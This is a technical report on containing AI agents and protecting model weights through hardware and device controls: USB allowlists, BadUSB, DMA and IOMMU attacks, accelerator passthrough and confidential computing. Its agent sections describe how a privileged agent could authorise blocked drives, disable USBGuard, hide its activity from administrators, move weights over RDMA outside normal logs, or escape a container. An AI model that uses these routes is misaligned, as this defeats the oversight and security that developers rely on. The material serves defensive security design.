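Service staff need ports only occasionally, but often urgently. Some Dell servers have an "All Ports Off (Dynamic)" setting for the front ports. According to the copy of a Dell manual on Manuals.online, it lets an authorised user turn these ports on and off without restarting the server. This suits a cluster where a restart would interrupt a long job, but it also means administrators can't rely on a restart to alert them that someone has reopened a port.

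Thiergart and colleagues require that a fully cleared employee escort vendors continuously in Red Zones and that the site log everything the vendors do. The escort can see which socket a technician uses but not what data passes through it. If the technician needs to load diagnostic software, the site should supply the drive and keep it afterwards.

Exceptions like these account for much of the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) advises water utilities to allow access to physical ports only through approved exceptions. It rates the impact of this measure as high, but it also rates the complexity as high and marks the cost with four dollar signs.

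### A rack server with its front ports blocked

Suppose a site glues shut the front USB port, micro-USB port and display connector of an XE9680 and does nothing else. Many other paths into and out of the server remain, according to Dell's technical guide:

| What remains | Where | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One USB 2.0 and one USB 3.0 port | Rear | Attaching drives, keyboards or network adapters |
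| Display connector | Rear | Viewing or recording the server's screen output |
| 8 or 16 drive bays | Front | Swapping drives while the server runs |
| 10 expansion slots | Front | Network traffic through installed cards, or adding new cards |
| Two built-in network ports | Rear | Network traffic |
| Optional network card with up to four ports | Rear | Network traffic |
| iDRAC network port | Rear | Controlling the server remotely |
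| Start-up module with two small drives | Rear | Copying or replacing the operating system |
| Power and identification buttons | Front and rear | Shutting down the server or resetting iDRAC |
| Pull-out label | Front | Reading network addresses and sometimes the default iDRAC password |
| Status lights, fans and power cables | Front and rear | Signals that someone could observe or measure |
| Connectors, jumpers and memory | Inside | Changes by anyone who opens the case |

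An agent on this server loses almost nothing. It can still use the network cards and internal drives, and it may be able to reach iDRAC.

Anyone who can reach the rack could plug a flash drive into the back or pull a drive out of the front. In one configuration that Dell used for noise tests, each of the eight drives holds 15.36 terabytes, enough for fifteen copies of a one-terabyte model. Dell supports self-encrypting drives, which would be unreadable if stolen, as long as the keys were kept elsewhere. But an insider could still insert his own unencrypted drive for the agent to fill.

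If the administrators ordered the server with a secure default iDRAC password and never changed it, he could also get in by reading the password off the label on the front and connecting a laptop to the iDRAC port at the back.

The site could close several of these paths at moderate cost by changing the default password, switching off the rear USB ports in firmware and locking the rack on both sides. Dell also sells a security bezel for the front. The network connections have to stay because the server can't do its job without them.

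Closing the rear USB and display ports as well would make repairs depend on iDRAC. Dell's support article gives only two ways to check the port settings, through iDRAC's network connection or with a monitor and keyboard. A site that can't connect a monitor and keyboard has to keep iDRAC reachable, and iDRAC gives an intruder or an agent far more control over the server than a USB port would.

The same plan would not work on every server. Some of Dell's newer AI servers have their high-speed network connectors and BMC port on the front, next to a USB port, according to a Dell specification sheet. Blocking every front port on one of these servers would disconnect it from the cluster.

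## Accepting some USB devices and refusing others in the operating system

A workstation needs some of its USB ports, so its operating system has to accept some devices and refuse others. It does this after enumeration, when it has read the device's descriptors, and before a driver starts working with the device. Linux and Windows both let administrators control this step, but by default they accept any device they have a driver for.

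### Device authorisation on Linux

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a setting called `authorized` for each attached USB device. If the value is 1, the kernel configures the device and drivers can bind to it. If the value is 0, the device stays connected but nothing can use it. Only root, the Linux administrator account, can change the value.

Each USB controller also has a default for newly attached devices. *Authorizing (or not) your USB devices to connect to the system* (Perez-Gonzalez, 2007), part of the kernel's documentation, lists three options: 0 authorises no devices, 1 authorises all of them and is the normal setting, and 2 authorises only those on internal ports. According to a note published with the text, a developer added option 2 for Chrome OS so that built-in devices could start immediately while external ones waited for a decision.

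The root user can also authorise each of a device's interfaces separately. For example, if a headset's volume buttons register as a keyboard, the root user could block the keyboard interface and keep the sound.

The kernel can authorise or refuse a USB device, but another program has to decide which to do. Perez-Gonzalez sketches a script that authorises only devices of a chosen type, then warns that checking the class and type is about the worst verification possible, because anyone with a kit for building USB devices can fake them. His script for storage drives briefly authorises the drive, mounts it and checks it for a secret file. He calls this "lame" too, since anyone who borrows the drive can copy the file, and recommends certificates instead.

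Administrators can also block a driver. Most Linux systems load USB drivers as separate modules, and a line in a configuration file can stop the storage module from loading. If that line uses the `blacklist` keyword, it only prevents automatic loading, and root can still load the module by name. Driver blocking also can't distinguish the organisation's encrypted drives from any others. It doesn't cover most phones either, since Linux programs usually exchange files with a phone without using the storage driver.

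### USBGuard

USBGuard is a free program that runs in the background and uses a list of rules to decide whether to authorise each USB device. It checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. According to Ubuntu Manpages' *usbguard-rules.conf*, an "allow" rule authorises the device, a "block" rule leaves it attached but unusable, and a "reject" rule removes it from the system until someone plugs it in again. If no rule matches, USBGuard blocks the device by default.

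A USBGuard rule can match a device's vendor and product numbers, serial number, port or set of interfaces. It can also match a hash, a short fingerprint that USBGuard computes from the device's attributes and descriptors. The manual recommends the hash for identifying a single device. But the device supplies the data for the hash, so another device that reports the same data would have the same hash.

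USBGuard can generate the first list for administrators by allowing everything attached at that moment, including any malicious device already plugged in. When a device has no serial number, the generated rule ties it to its current port. USBGuard's *Rule language* explains that this makes it harder to substitute another device, because the real one will occupy that port most of the time.

USBGuard can't allow or refuse devices until it has started. A fake keyboard attached while the computer boots might be able to type before then, so the kernel's default should also be set to refuse external devices from the start.

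### A worked allowlist

The following USBGuard rules would let a workstation accept one keyboard and one encrypted drive. The device numbers are invented, and the line numbers are for reference and aren't part of the rules.

```
1  reject with-interface all-of { 08:*:* 03:*:* }
2  allow id 1111:0001 with-interface equals { 03:01:01 } via-port "1-2"
3  allow id 2222:0001 serial "ENC-0042" with-interface equals { 08:06:50 }
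4  block with-interface one-of { 08:*:* }
5  reject
```

In the interface codes, 08 means storage and 03 means a human interface device, such as a keyboard or mouse. The next two numbers narrow the type, and an asterisk matches any value. Rule 5 has no conditions, so it matches every device that reaches it.

| Device | Interfaces it reports | First matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted keyboard, in port 1-2 | Keyboard | 2 | Allowed |
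| Permitted encrypted drive | Storage | 3 | Allowed |
| Unknown drive | Storage | 4 | Blocked |
| Device with storage and keyboard functions | Storage and keyboard | 1 | Rejected |

The keyboard has no storage interface, so it passes rule 1 and matches rule 2. The encrypted drive has no keyboard interface, so it also passes rule 1. Its numbers don't match rule 2, but it matches rule 3. Neither the unknown drive's numbers nor its serial number match rule 3, so rule 4 blocks it. A technician could still approve it without unplugging it.

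The combined device matches rule 1, so it would be rejected even if it copied the encrypted drive's ID numbers and serial number. Rule 3 also gives some protection, because `equals` requires the device to have exactly the listed interfaces. If the administrator had written `one-of` and put rule 3 first, a copy of the encrypted drive with a hidden keyboard would be accepted.

This list would also reject the mouse, any external hub and probably a built-in camera, so a real workstation would need a few more rules. Rule 2 could also lock a user out if the keyboard's port number changed. According to the manual, some computers renumber their ports after a restart.

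None of the rules checks whether the drive is encrypted. Rule 3 identifies a drive that the organisation believes is encrypted, but someone could reformat that drive without changing its serial number. The rule also doesn't limit what people can do with the drive once USBGuard allows it, so anyone with permission to write to it can fill it with model weights.

### Device installation on Windows

Windows controls the same step through device-installation policies. When someone attaches a new device, Windows reads its identification strings, compares them with those in the available driver packages and installs the package that matches best. An administrator can allow or prevent installation for particular devices, models or classes, or for all removable devices.

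By default, any policy that prevents installation overrides every policy that allows it, so an administrator who blocked all printers could not make an exception for one. Microsoft's *Manage Device Installation with Group Policy* recommends turning on a "layered" order, in which the more specific policy takes precedence. A policy for one device then overrides a policy for its model, which overrides a policy for its class.

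Microsoft's last example blocks USB devices in general but allows one flash drive. The administrator also has to allow the USB controller and hubs between the drive and the computer, because Windows blocks everything connected through a blocked hub. Leaving out a hub could block the user's keyboard and mouse.

The example allows more devices than it seems to. The drive's identifier, `USBSTOR\DiskGeneric_Flash_Disk______8.07`, describes a make, model and revision, so another drive of the same model would also match. To allow only one drive, an administrator can use its device instance ID, which usually includes the serial number if the drive has one. The example also blocks only two classes, one for controllers and hubs and one for USB devices that belong to no other class. Keyboards have their own class, so a flash drive that identified itself as a simple keyboard would probably still work.

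These policies normally affect only new device installations. An administrator can extend them to devices that are already installed, but Microsoft warns that doing this for the whole disk-drive class could block the disk that Windows starts from.

### Read and write permissions for storage

Windows can also let people read from a drive but not write to it. Microsoft's *Policy CSP*, a reference for these settings, describes a setting that denies write access to all removable disks and mentions another that denies it only to disks not protected by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. The first setting is more useful to an AI developer worried about theft, because a researcher could still bring in a dataset but couldn't copy a model onto the drive. The BitLocker setting would let an insider leave with an encrypted copy.

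A separate group of settings covers phones and media players. Microsoft warns that these settings can't completely block removable storage. They may block the protocols that phones use to transfer files but still let the user open an ordinary USB drive in Windows Explorer.

Microsoft's paid security product, Defender for Endpoint, offers finer control. Its rules can depend on the user, the device, the file type and whether someone is reading, writing or running a file. According to Microsoft's *Device control overview*, its device control doesn't support servers, so it could protect researchers' Windows workstations but not a Windows server running an agent.

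### BadUSB

All these rules rely on what the device reports about itself, so a BadUSB drive that poses as a keyboard can get past them. Karsten Nohl, Sascha Krißler and Jakob Lell presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference in 2014. It works because a flash drive contains a small processor whose firmware handles the USB protocol, and on many drives anyone can replace this firmware. Scanning the drive's files wouldn't reveal the change, because the firmware isn't stored among them. Other researchers published working code two months later.

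Criminals have used the same method. In March 2020 the FBI warned that a group called FIN7 was mailing USB drives to companies, in one case with a letter about a gift card. When someone plugged in the drive, it acted as a keyboard, opened a command window and downloaded malware. By November 2021 the group was targeting defence companies.

The example allowlist would stop a drive like this in most cases, because the drive would identify itself as a keyboard with the wrong numbers and rule 5 would reject it. To get past rule 2, the attacker would have to copy the permitted keyboard's numbers and use its port. An outsider mailing drives at random is unlikely to manage this, but an insider can look up the keyboard's model and unplug it to free the port.

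USBGuard can also refuse a second keyboard while an allowed one is connected. This works well when someone plugs in a drive out of curiosity and the drive poses as a keyboard, but an insider can get around it by unplugging the first keyboard.

### Asking the user what a device should be

GoodUSB, a research system for Linux, prompts the user to say what a newly attached device is supposed to do. If the user says it is a flash drive, GoodUSB can block any keyboard function the device reports. Angel and colleagues add that GoodUSB first loads the device in an isolated environment. The main drawback is an interruption each time someone connects a new device.

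GoodUSB depends on an honest and attentive user. *USBCaptchaIn* criticises it because the user may make a mistake or deliberately give the wrong answer. An insider would approve a device he attached himself. An unattended server has nobody to answer the question, and an AI agent that can control the mouse and read the screen might be able to answer it itself.

USBCaptchaIn puts a box with a 2.1-inch display between the device and the computer. When a device identifies itself as a keyboard or mouse, the box shows a code that the user has to enter with that device, so the user doesn't have to judge whether to trust it. A flash drive that identifies itself as a keyboard can't read the display, and the box refuses it after too many wrong attempts.

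For storage, the box checks whether protected computers wrote the data on the drive. It keeps a tree of hashes on the drive and a signature on the top hash, so it can verify one block without reading the rest. If an ordinary computer has changed the data, the box refuses to pass it on. Doubling the amount of data adds roughly one step to each check, but this isn't a measure of transfer speed.

The test proves that a person is using the keyboard, but not that the keyboard is harmless. The designers assume that physical keyboards and mice are trustworthy. Someone could hide an extra chip in a real keyboard, and its owner would still approve the keyboard by entering the code.

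A more basic problem for AI developers is that USBCaptchaIn deliberately lets data flow from protected computers to ordinary ones, because its designers wanted to keep malware out of industrial control systems. An insider could plug in a drive, copy a model to it through USBCaptchaIn and read the drive at home.

### Filtering traffic with Cinch

The kernel has to communicate with a USB device before a rule can refuse it. According to Angel and colleagues, about half of the USB entries in the main public database of software flaws involve enumeration, the process in which the kernel identifies a newly connected device. A malicious device could exploit such a flaw before USBGuard could block it.

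Cinch avoids this by using an IOMMU (hardware that limits which memory a device can reach) to confine the USB controller to its untrusted virtual machine. Its gateway can drop traffic that breaks the USB specification or resembles a known attack. It can also allow some of a device's functions and refuse others.

Angel and colleagues tested Cinch on 18 known attacks. It stopped 16 at the first attempt, and the other two after the developers added signatures for them. Angel and colleagues also tested Cinch against 10,000 randomly generated devices. It blocked them all, but this shows little because none of those devices harmed an unprotected computer either.

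A more demanding test used attacks that Cinch's developers had not seen. Some of the researchers worked separately as attackers and were allowed to insert new flaws into the operating system. By the last round they had Cinch's source code and 23 attacks. Cinch stopped 18, and one more after the developers studied recordings of the attacks. The remaining four changed their content each time, so signatures couldn't catch them. The attackers were colleagues of the developers, and a determined outsider might have found more.

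Stricter filtering also causes problems for legitimate devices. Nearly every device the researchers tested departed slightly from the USB specification. They had to remove one of their signatures because it stopped the computer from using any drive with a common file format.

Besides slowing transfers, Cinch uses a lot of processing power. Copying a file from a fast USB 3 drive took 38.2% of the processor's capacity with Cinch and 5.6% without it. That might be acceptable on a workstation where people occasionally copy files, but less so on a machine that constantly reads from external drives.

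### Cryptographic authentication

If a device could prove its identity, the host wouldn't have to rely on its descriptors. An organisation could install a certificate and a secret key on each approved keyboard and refuse all others. A BadUSB drive could still copy an approved keyboard's name and ID numbers, but it couldn't answer the host's authentication challenge correctly without the key.

Angel and colleagues built a version of this for existing devices. A small computer with its own certificate sits between the device and the host and encrypts the USB traffic using TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. One person made the prototype in less than two days.

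The Cinch prototype slowed storage transfers. A USB 2 flash drive transferred 181.6 megabits per second when connected directly, 145.6 through Cinch, and 35.4 through Cinch with encryption. A full round trip took less than 2.5 milliseconds, so the added delay was too short to notice on a keyboard.

The certificate belongs to the adapter, so someone who unplugs the approved keyboard and plugs a BadUSB drive into the same adapter would probably pass the check. Putting the key inside the keyboard would prevent this swap, but the organisation would still have to trust the keyboard's firmware. Manufacturers can make devices that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but *USBCaptchaIn* points out that this protects the host only if people use only those devices.

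### Which of these measures are in use

Organisations can already use the operating systems' own controls. The Windows policies are built into its business editions, and USBGuard is available for major Linux distributions. Red Hat's *Using USBGuard* documents the tool for companies that run its version of Linux. Availability does not show how many organisations have turned the controls on, and the permissive defaults suggest that many have not.

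GoodUSB, USBCaptchaIn and Cinch began as research prototypes, and there is little sign that organisations use them in normal operations. Some related products have reached users. Qubes, a security-focused operating system, can put USB devices in a separate virtual machine, much as Cinch does. Qubes can pass storage safely to other virtual machines, but its developers warn that passing keyboards and mice is risky. In 2017 a developer released the USG, a dongle that acts as a hardware firewall for a USB port.

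Authentication has progressed the least, because buyers still can't expect standard keyboards and flash drives to carry certificates. An AI developer could build or order authenticated devices for a few sensitive workstations, but on most machines it will have to rely on allowlists and physical control of the ports.

### An agent on the machine

An agent running under an ordinary Linux account can't authorise a device or edit USBGuard's rules, because both require root by default. On Windows, it can't change device installation policies without administrator rights.

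The protection on Linux depends on how administrators configure USBGuard. Programs send it commands through an interface, and Ubuntu Manpages' *usbguard-daemon.conf* warns that leaving the interface's access list unset lets every local user change the policy. An agent running as a local user could then change it without breaking in.

Even the USBGuard manual's "reasonably safe" example is risky on a workstation with a coding agent. It lets a chosen user authorise devices, so a researcher can approve a new mouse without calling an administrator. If the agent runs under the researcher's account, it can approve devices too, including a drive that USBGuard has just blocked. The developer should run the agent under a separate account without this permission.

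Giving the agent a separate account also helps with devices that the rules allow. USBGuard and Windows installation policies apply to the whole machine, so an encrypted drive that the researcher can use may also be available to the agent. File permissions can stop the agent's account from writing to it. Defender can also distinguish between accounts on a Windows workstation. USBFILTER, another research system for Linux, controls which programs can use a device, so it could let a backup program write to the drive and refuse the agent, even if both run under the same account.

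An agent with root access can authorise a blocked drive with one command that writes a 1 to the drive's setting, without changing USBGuard's rules. It could also add a rule or stop USBGuard. It might even regain access to a rejected device, since restarting the USB controller from software usually makes the kernel enumerate everything again.

On Windows, an agent with administrator rights can change the local policy or the registry entries that store it. A setting that exempts administrators from the installation rules is off by default, but administrators can still get around the rules by changing the policy first. If a central server manages the policy, it will eventually restore the original settings, but the agent could copy a small file, such as a password or an encryption key, in much less time.

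An agent that controls the kernel can ignore the authorisation setting, load its own driver and communicate directly with the USB controller, all without changing any policy. It can also make the system report that a USB drive is still blocked, so an administrator who checked USBGuard on that machine would see nothing wrong.

USBGuard writes its audit log to a local file by default. Sending each entry to another machine immediately would preserve the record of a drive being attached, provided the agent didn't already control the kernel when that happened. Defender sends events about blocked devices to a central service where the security team can search them. If a server stopped sending these records, or reported a blocked drive that nobody on site could explain, someone would need to inspect its ports in person.

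## Devices that can read the host's memory, including AI accelerators

USBGuard and similar controls decide whether the host will exchange messages with a USB device. Some devices also read and write the host's memory directly. These include accelerators, so an AI developer can't ban all such devices from its servers.

### Direct memory access over PCI Express and Thunderbolt

PCI Express (PCIe) is the bus that connects network cards, fast storage and accelerators to the processor and main memory. A PCIe device can itself request a read or write at a particular memory address, whereas a flash drive sends messages to the USB controller, which then writes to memory.

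Letting devices access memory directly makes computers much faster. Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues explain in *Thunderclap* (2019) that a 40-gigabit network card can handle up to 60 million packets per second, which may take around 100 million memory operations per second in each direction. If the processor had to copy all this data itself, it would have little time for anything else.

The same shortcut bypasses the operating system's security. File permissions and passwords work because programs have to request access from the operating system. A device with direct memory access (DMA) can skip that request and read an open file from memory, along with any passwords and disk encryption keys stored there. Locking the screen doesn't help, because the data stays in memory. If the device can also write, it can replace parts of the operating system, including the code that checks permissions.

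Most PCIe devices sit inside the case, so locking the case gives them some protection. Thunderbolt, a cabling system from Intel, extends PCIe outside the case. Since version 3 it has used the USB Type-C connector, so the same socket may accept a flash drive, a charger or a device with DMA, and their plugs look the same. A site that glues its older USB sockets shut but keeps a Thunderbolt port for charging may have left the more dangerous port open.

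### How an IOMMU checks each access

An IOMMU sits between the devices and main memory. The operating system gives it tables listing the memory each device may use. When a device requests an address, the IOMMU looks it up in these tables, checks whether the device may read or write there, and translates it into a physical address. The tables divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes each.

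Suppose a server has one network card. Physical page 5 holds network packets, and physical page 9 holds the disk's encryption key. The operating system gives the card a single table entry, which maps the card's page 1 to physical page 5 and allows reading and writing.

| Card's request | Table entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read byte 200 of page 1 | Physical page 5, read and write | The card receives byte 200 of physical page 5 |
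| Read byte 40 of page 9 | None | The IOMMU refuses |
| Read byte 200 of page 5 | None | The IOMMU refuses |

The last request fails because the card has to use its own page numbers. Without an IOMMU, the second request would have returned part of the encryption key.

The card may still have access to more than the packet. A packet of 1,500 bytes leaves 2,596 bytes of the page free, and the card can read anything the operating system stores there. The card may also keep its access after it has finished, because the operating system deletes the table entry but the IOMMU may keep a copy in its cache. Until the operating system clears that copy, the card can still access page 5, which may now hold something else. Clearing the cache immediately would prevent this, but Markettos and colleagues cite research in which it reduced the throughput of fast devices by up to 80%.

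The operating system fills in the IOMMU's tables, so an AI agent with administrator rights on the host can change them. It would rarely need to, since it can already read the host's memory. On an ordinary host, an IOMMU therefore protects against malicious devices and the people who attach them, but not against a privileged agent.

### Thunderclap and Thunderspy

Security researchers had widely believed that turning on the IOMMU would stop DMA attacks. Earlier attack devices scanned memory for something they could read. Markettos and colleagues built one that also worked as a network card, so the operating system loaded a driver and shared memory with it. They tested it on nine laptops, desktops and servers running versions of Windows, macOS, Linux and FreeBSD.

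Many of these systems didn't use the IOMMU, and only macOS turned it on by default. Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 left all memory exposed. Windows 10 Enterprise used the IOMMU only for an optional security feature and still left the main operating system's memory almost entirely exposed.

Turning on the IOMMU was not enough either. On macOS, all devices shared one IOMMU table, and the fake card could read another network card's traffic, including data that a VPN was meant to protect. The researchers also gained full administrator control on macOS and FreeBSD. Linux gave each device its own table, but the fake card could report support for a feature that lets devices translate addresses in advance. Linux then enabled the feature, which let the card reach any physical address without a check.

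The researchers began reporting the problems to vendors in 2016. Apple blocked the specific route to administrator control, though other data remained exposed. Microsoft introduced Kernel DMA Protection in version 1803 of Windows 10, which uses the IOMMU to restrict Thunderbolt devices. It needed new firmware, so updating Windows on an older laptop usually wasn't enough. Intel changed Linux to turn on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports and disable the advance-translation feature. FreeBSD's developers said malicious devices were outside the threats they covered, but asked to see the paper. Watson (2025) says in *Thunderclap*, a later lecture on the work, that it also led to changes in the specification for USB4, the successor to USB 3.

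Some computers also asked the user to approve each new Thunderbolt device. This protection was weak because the prompt showed only a name, and someone could replace the circuit board inside an approved device without triggering another prompt.

In 2020 Björn Ruytenberg of Eindhoven University of Technology showed that an attacker could also switch off the approval system. His attack, Thunderspy, required a few minutes alone with a computer and a way to open its case. The attacker rewrote the Thunderbolt controller's firmware so that it would accept any device, then used DMA to get past the lock screen. Intel said that Kernel DMA Protection and its equivalents defended against the attack. Many older computers lacked this protection, and Ruytenberg argued that a software update couldn't fix the underlying flaws.

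Both attacks require someone to attach or tamper with hardware. An outsider could leave a malicious charger in a meeting room, or an insider could bring one to a workstation. An agent can't do either, but it might be able to alter the firmware of a device already in the machine. Markettos and colleagues include compromised firmware among the threats they consider.

### Protection on current systems

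Recent Windows computers with Thunderbolt or USB4 ports generally support Kernel DMA Protection, and the System Information tool shows whether it is on. Linux can report whether the IOMMU protects a computer's Thunderbolt ports. Macs with Apple processors have separate IOMMUs for devices that use DMA. Administrators should still check each machine, because firmware settings can turn the protection off on many PCs.

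These measures make a casual attack through a Thunderbolt port much harder. *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), a post by the Thunderclap researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, still advised caution with unfamiliar USB-C devices, especially in public places.

The vendors' changes mainly covered external ports, but a server's accelerators sit inside the case, where the operating system usually trusts devices more. Linux administrators can also let the host's own devices bypass address translation to improve performance, and often do so on servers.

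Accelerators give administrators a particular reason to do this. Markettos and colleagues found that graphics processors used many small blocks of memory spread over a wide area, whereas network cards kept reusing small regions. They cite an IOMMU cache that holds 64 translations, enough to cover only 256 kilobytes with ordinary pages. A busy accelerator would therefore constantly need translations that weren't in the cache. Larger pages of 2 megabytes would raise the coverage to 128 megabytes, but programs can't always arrange their data to suit them.

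### Passing an accelerator through to a virtual machine

An accelerator is usually a PCIe device with its own processor and memory. A program on the host prepares data, and the driver passes its memory address to the accelerator. The accelerator then copies the data into its own memory by DMA and returns the results the same way. Model weights loaded this way are readable in the host's memory before they reach the accelerator, unless they are encrypted.

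If an agent runs directly on the host under an ordinary account, the driver has to stop it from using the accelerator to read other users' memory. A flaw in the driver could therefore give the agent access that its account doesn't allow. Containers usually share the host's driver too, and flaws in the software that connects them to accelerators can also let an agent escape the container.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) defines passthrough as assigning one or more entire physical accelerators to one virtual machine. Only the driver inside that machine uses them.

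On Linux, the administrator first detaches the accelerator from its normal driver on the host. The hypervisor then maps the virtual machine's memory in the accelerator's IOMMU table. When the virtual machine starts, it finds the accelerator on its own PCIe bus and loads a driver. If that driver tells the accelerator to read an address, the IOMMU translates the address to wherever the hypervisor placed that part of the virtual machine's memory. In the operations guide for its secure AI systems, NVIDIA tells administrators not to install the accelerator's driver on the host.

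This restricts an agent much more, because the hypervisor controls the IOMMU's table. The agent can program the accelerator however it likes, but as long as the IOMMU checks every access, the accelerator can't read the memory of the host or of another virtual machine.

Some traffic may never reach the IOMMU, because devices connected to the same PCIe switch can sometimes communicate directly. Markettos and colleagues describe an earlier attack that recorded keystrokes through a kind of device-to-device request that the IOMMU doesn't control. Administrators can configure many switches to send such traffic to the IOMMU, but this slows direct transfers between accelerators. The advance-translation feature also has legitimate uses in servers, and where it is on, the IOMMU accepts the accelerator's addresses as properly translated.

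The IOMMU also does not protect the virtual machine from its own accelerator. In an ordinary passthrough setup, the accelerator can reach all of the virtual machine's memory, so a compromised accelerator could read all of it.

The accelerator's own memory is also outside the IOMMU's control. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears it between jobs, the next user may be able to read data the last one left behind. They also cite research showing that Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, can make models on graphics processors much less accurate. After testing an untrusted agent, a developer should therefore reset the accelerator, clear its memory and check its firmware before reusing it.

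The Thunderclap tests did not measure how well passthrough contains a virtual machine, which the researchers treat as a related problem with different threats. The results therefore can't show how likely an agent is to escape through an accelerator.

### Connections between accelerators

Large models need many accelerators, which exchange data too quickly for it all to go through the host. NVIDIA's NVLink connects accelerators within a server or rack. Between racks, clusters use networks such as InfiniBand with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another computer's memory without involving that computer's processor.

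NVLink traffic between accelerators doesn't pass through the host's IOMMU. If an agent's virtual machine receives one of eight connected accelerators, the operator has to separately block that virtual machine from reaching the other seven over NVLink. A simpler option is to give all eight to the same virtual machine. NVIDIA says its Protected PCIe mode for Hopper accelerators does this and also assigns the four NVLink switches to that virtual machine. No other tenant then shares those connections, but the developer has to commit a whole server to one job.

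NVLink traffic is unencrypted in this Hopper mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a mode for Blackwell, the next generation, that encrypts it. But that mode may not have been ready for general use, because NVIDIA (2025) published release notes in the same month whose contents list includes only single-accelerator modes for Blackwell.

Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators that handle protected models to encrypt all connections between them and to verify each other's identity without relying on the host. This would protect weights from an insider or intruder who tapped a connection. It would do little against an agent authorised to run a job across those accelerators, because the accelerators would decrypt the data for the job.

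RDMA also makes monitoring harder, because firewall software in the host's operating system may not detect RDMA transfers. An agent with permission to use RDMA could therefore move model weights to another server without the transfer appearing in the usual network logs. The developer needs to restrict which machines can communicate by configuring the network equipment, where the agent has no administrator rights.

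### Keeping the host out of the accelerator's memory

The IOMMU protects the host from the accelerator. A developer may also want to protect the accelerator from the host, because otherwise anyone who takes over the host can read model weights as they are sent to the accelerator, and perhaps also in the accelerator's memory.

NIST's control SC-49 calls for hardware to separate security domains that the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to the accelerator and its host. They require the accelerator to block the host from accessing any memory that contains sensitive data, through DMA or any other method. The accelerator must also control this restriction itself, so that even an administrator on the host can't change it.

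In the arrangement the draft describes, weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them, and encrypts the data again before restoring access. An attacker who controlled the host would see only encrypted weights.

The accelerator also has to prove that it is genuine and running approved firmware before it receives the weights. This process, called attestation, uses a secret key stored in the hardware. The draft would require developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests would check, among other things, that the host can't read the protected memory and that the accelerators reject unsigned firmware.

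These measures protect the weights against an outside attacker who has broken into the host, a dishonest administrator, and an agent with administrator rights on the host. Most other controls in this field stop working once an agent has those rights. Even with these measures, an agent might still be able to combine legitimate accelerator commands in a way that reveals protected data. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current products have no mechanism to prevent it. Possible solutions they discuss include having the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, and allowing only larger, combined operations that the developer has verified won't leak data.

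### NVIDIA's confidential computing

The nearest commercial equivalent is NVIDIA's confidential computing, first released in 2023. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a feature of some Intel and AMD processors that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it. NVIDIA extends this protection to the accelerator.

The driver in the virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware first agree on an encryption key. The accelerator must then pass attestation before programs can run on it. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies the encrypted data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. The host can read the bounce buffer but doesn't have the key.

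The accelerator can use only the memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared, which limits the damage a malicious accelerator could do. The mode disables the accelerator's JTAG connection and limits the BMC to basic information about the accelerator's health.

Copying everything through a bounce buffer takes time. Blackwell also supports a newer method that encrypts data directly on the PCIe connection, but the processor must support it too. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described this method as a future alternative. NVIDIA claims that models on Blackwell can run at up to 98% of their normal speed with confidential computing, but that is the best case, and other workloads may slow down more. By June 2026, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also advertised confidential computing for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, including a version that covers a whole rack.

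Thiergart and colleagues name two gaps between these products and their standard. The first is that Blackwell relies on the processor's trusted environment to isolate memory and verify code, whereas SC-49, as they apply it, would require the accelerator to do both itself. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection might therefore get the weights without finding any flaw in the accelerator. Ascend-CC, a research design, leaves the processor out of the trusted part of the system, but wider use of this approach would depend on accelerator manufacturers.

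The second gap is that commercial products exclude physical attacks from the threats they are designed to stop, although NVIDIA's own description excludes only "sophisticated" ones. In it, Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" as covered, such as placing a device on the PCIe or memory connection to record data. This may be enough against an insider with a standard recording tool, but not for the SL5 draft, because a state attacker could take an accelerator apart in a laboratory.

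Outside researchers have had trouble checking NVIDIA's claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that public information about the system is incomplete and that only one component, the kernel module, is open source. The researchers tested what they could but had to speculate about how some parts work. They reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, another study, also describes the system as proprietary and difficult to inspect. A developer that relies on the feature is therefore trusting NVIDIA for much of its security.

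### Running an agent inside a confidential virtual machine

Confidential computing can make it harder to contain an agent, because it is designed to protect trustworthy software inside a virtual machine from a host that may not be trustworthy. When a developer tests an agent that might misbehave, the host is trustworthy and the software inside the virtual machine may not be.

If the developer puts the agent in a confidential virtual machine, the host can no longer inspect the machine's memory to see what the agent is doing. The full version of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also turns off the accelerator's performance counters, which might otherwise reveal an unexpected workload. The host can still limit the agent's network access or shut down the virtual machine, but it has less information for deciding when to do so.

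The agent may also gain access to the weights. If the weights are in the same virtual machine as the agent, and the agent has administrator rights there, encryption that protects them from the host does not protect them from the agent. The agent could copy the weights to any disk or network the virtual machine is allowed to use.

A developer can avoid this by running the model and the agent's tools in separate virtual machines. The machine that holds the weights can use confidential computing and accept only requests to run the model. The agent's commands run in an ordinary virtual machine, which the host can monitor and which doesn't need an accelerator for most tasks. An agent that takes over this second machine would still have to exploit the connection between the two to reach the weights.

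## Virtual devices and remote management controllers

Most AI agents run in a virtual machine or a container, so the devices they can use are mostly software. An administrator can remove a virtual device by changing the configuration. But the program that emulates the device runs on the host, so a flaw in it can let an agent escape its virtual machine.

### How a hypervisor imitates a device

An operating system is built to control hardware, even when it runs in a virtual machine. To read from a physical disk, its driver writes commands to registers, which are small storage locations at fixed addresses. In a virtual machine, those addresses don't connect to a physical disk.

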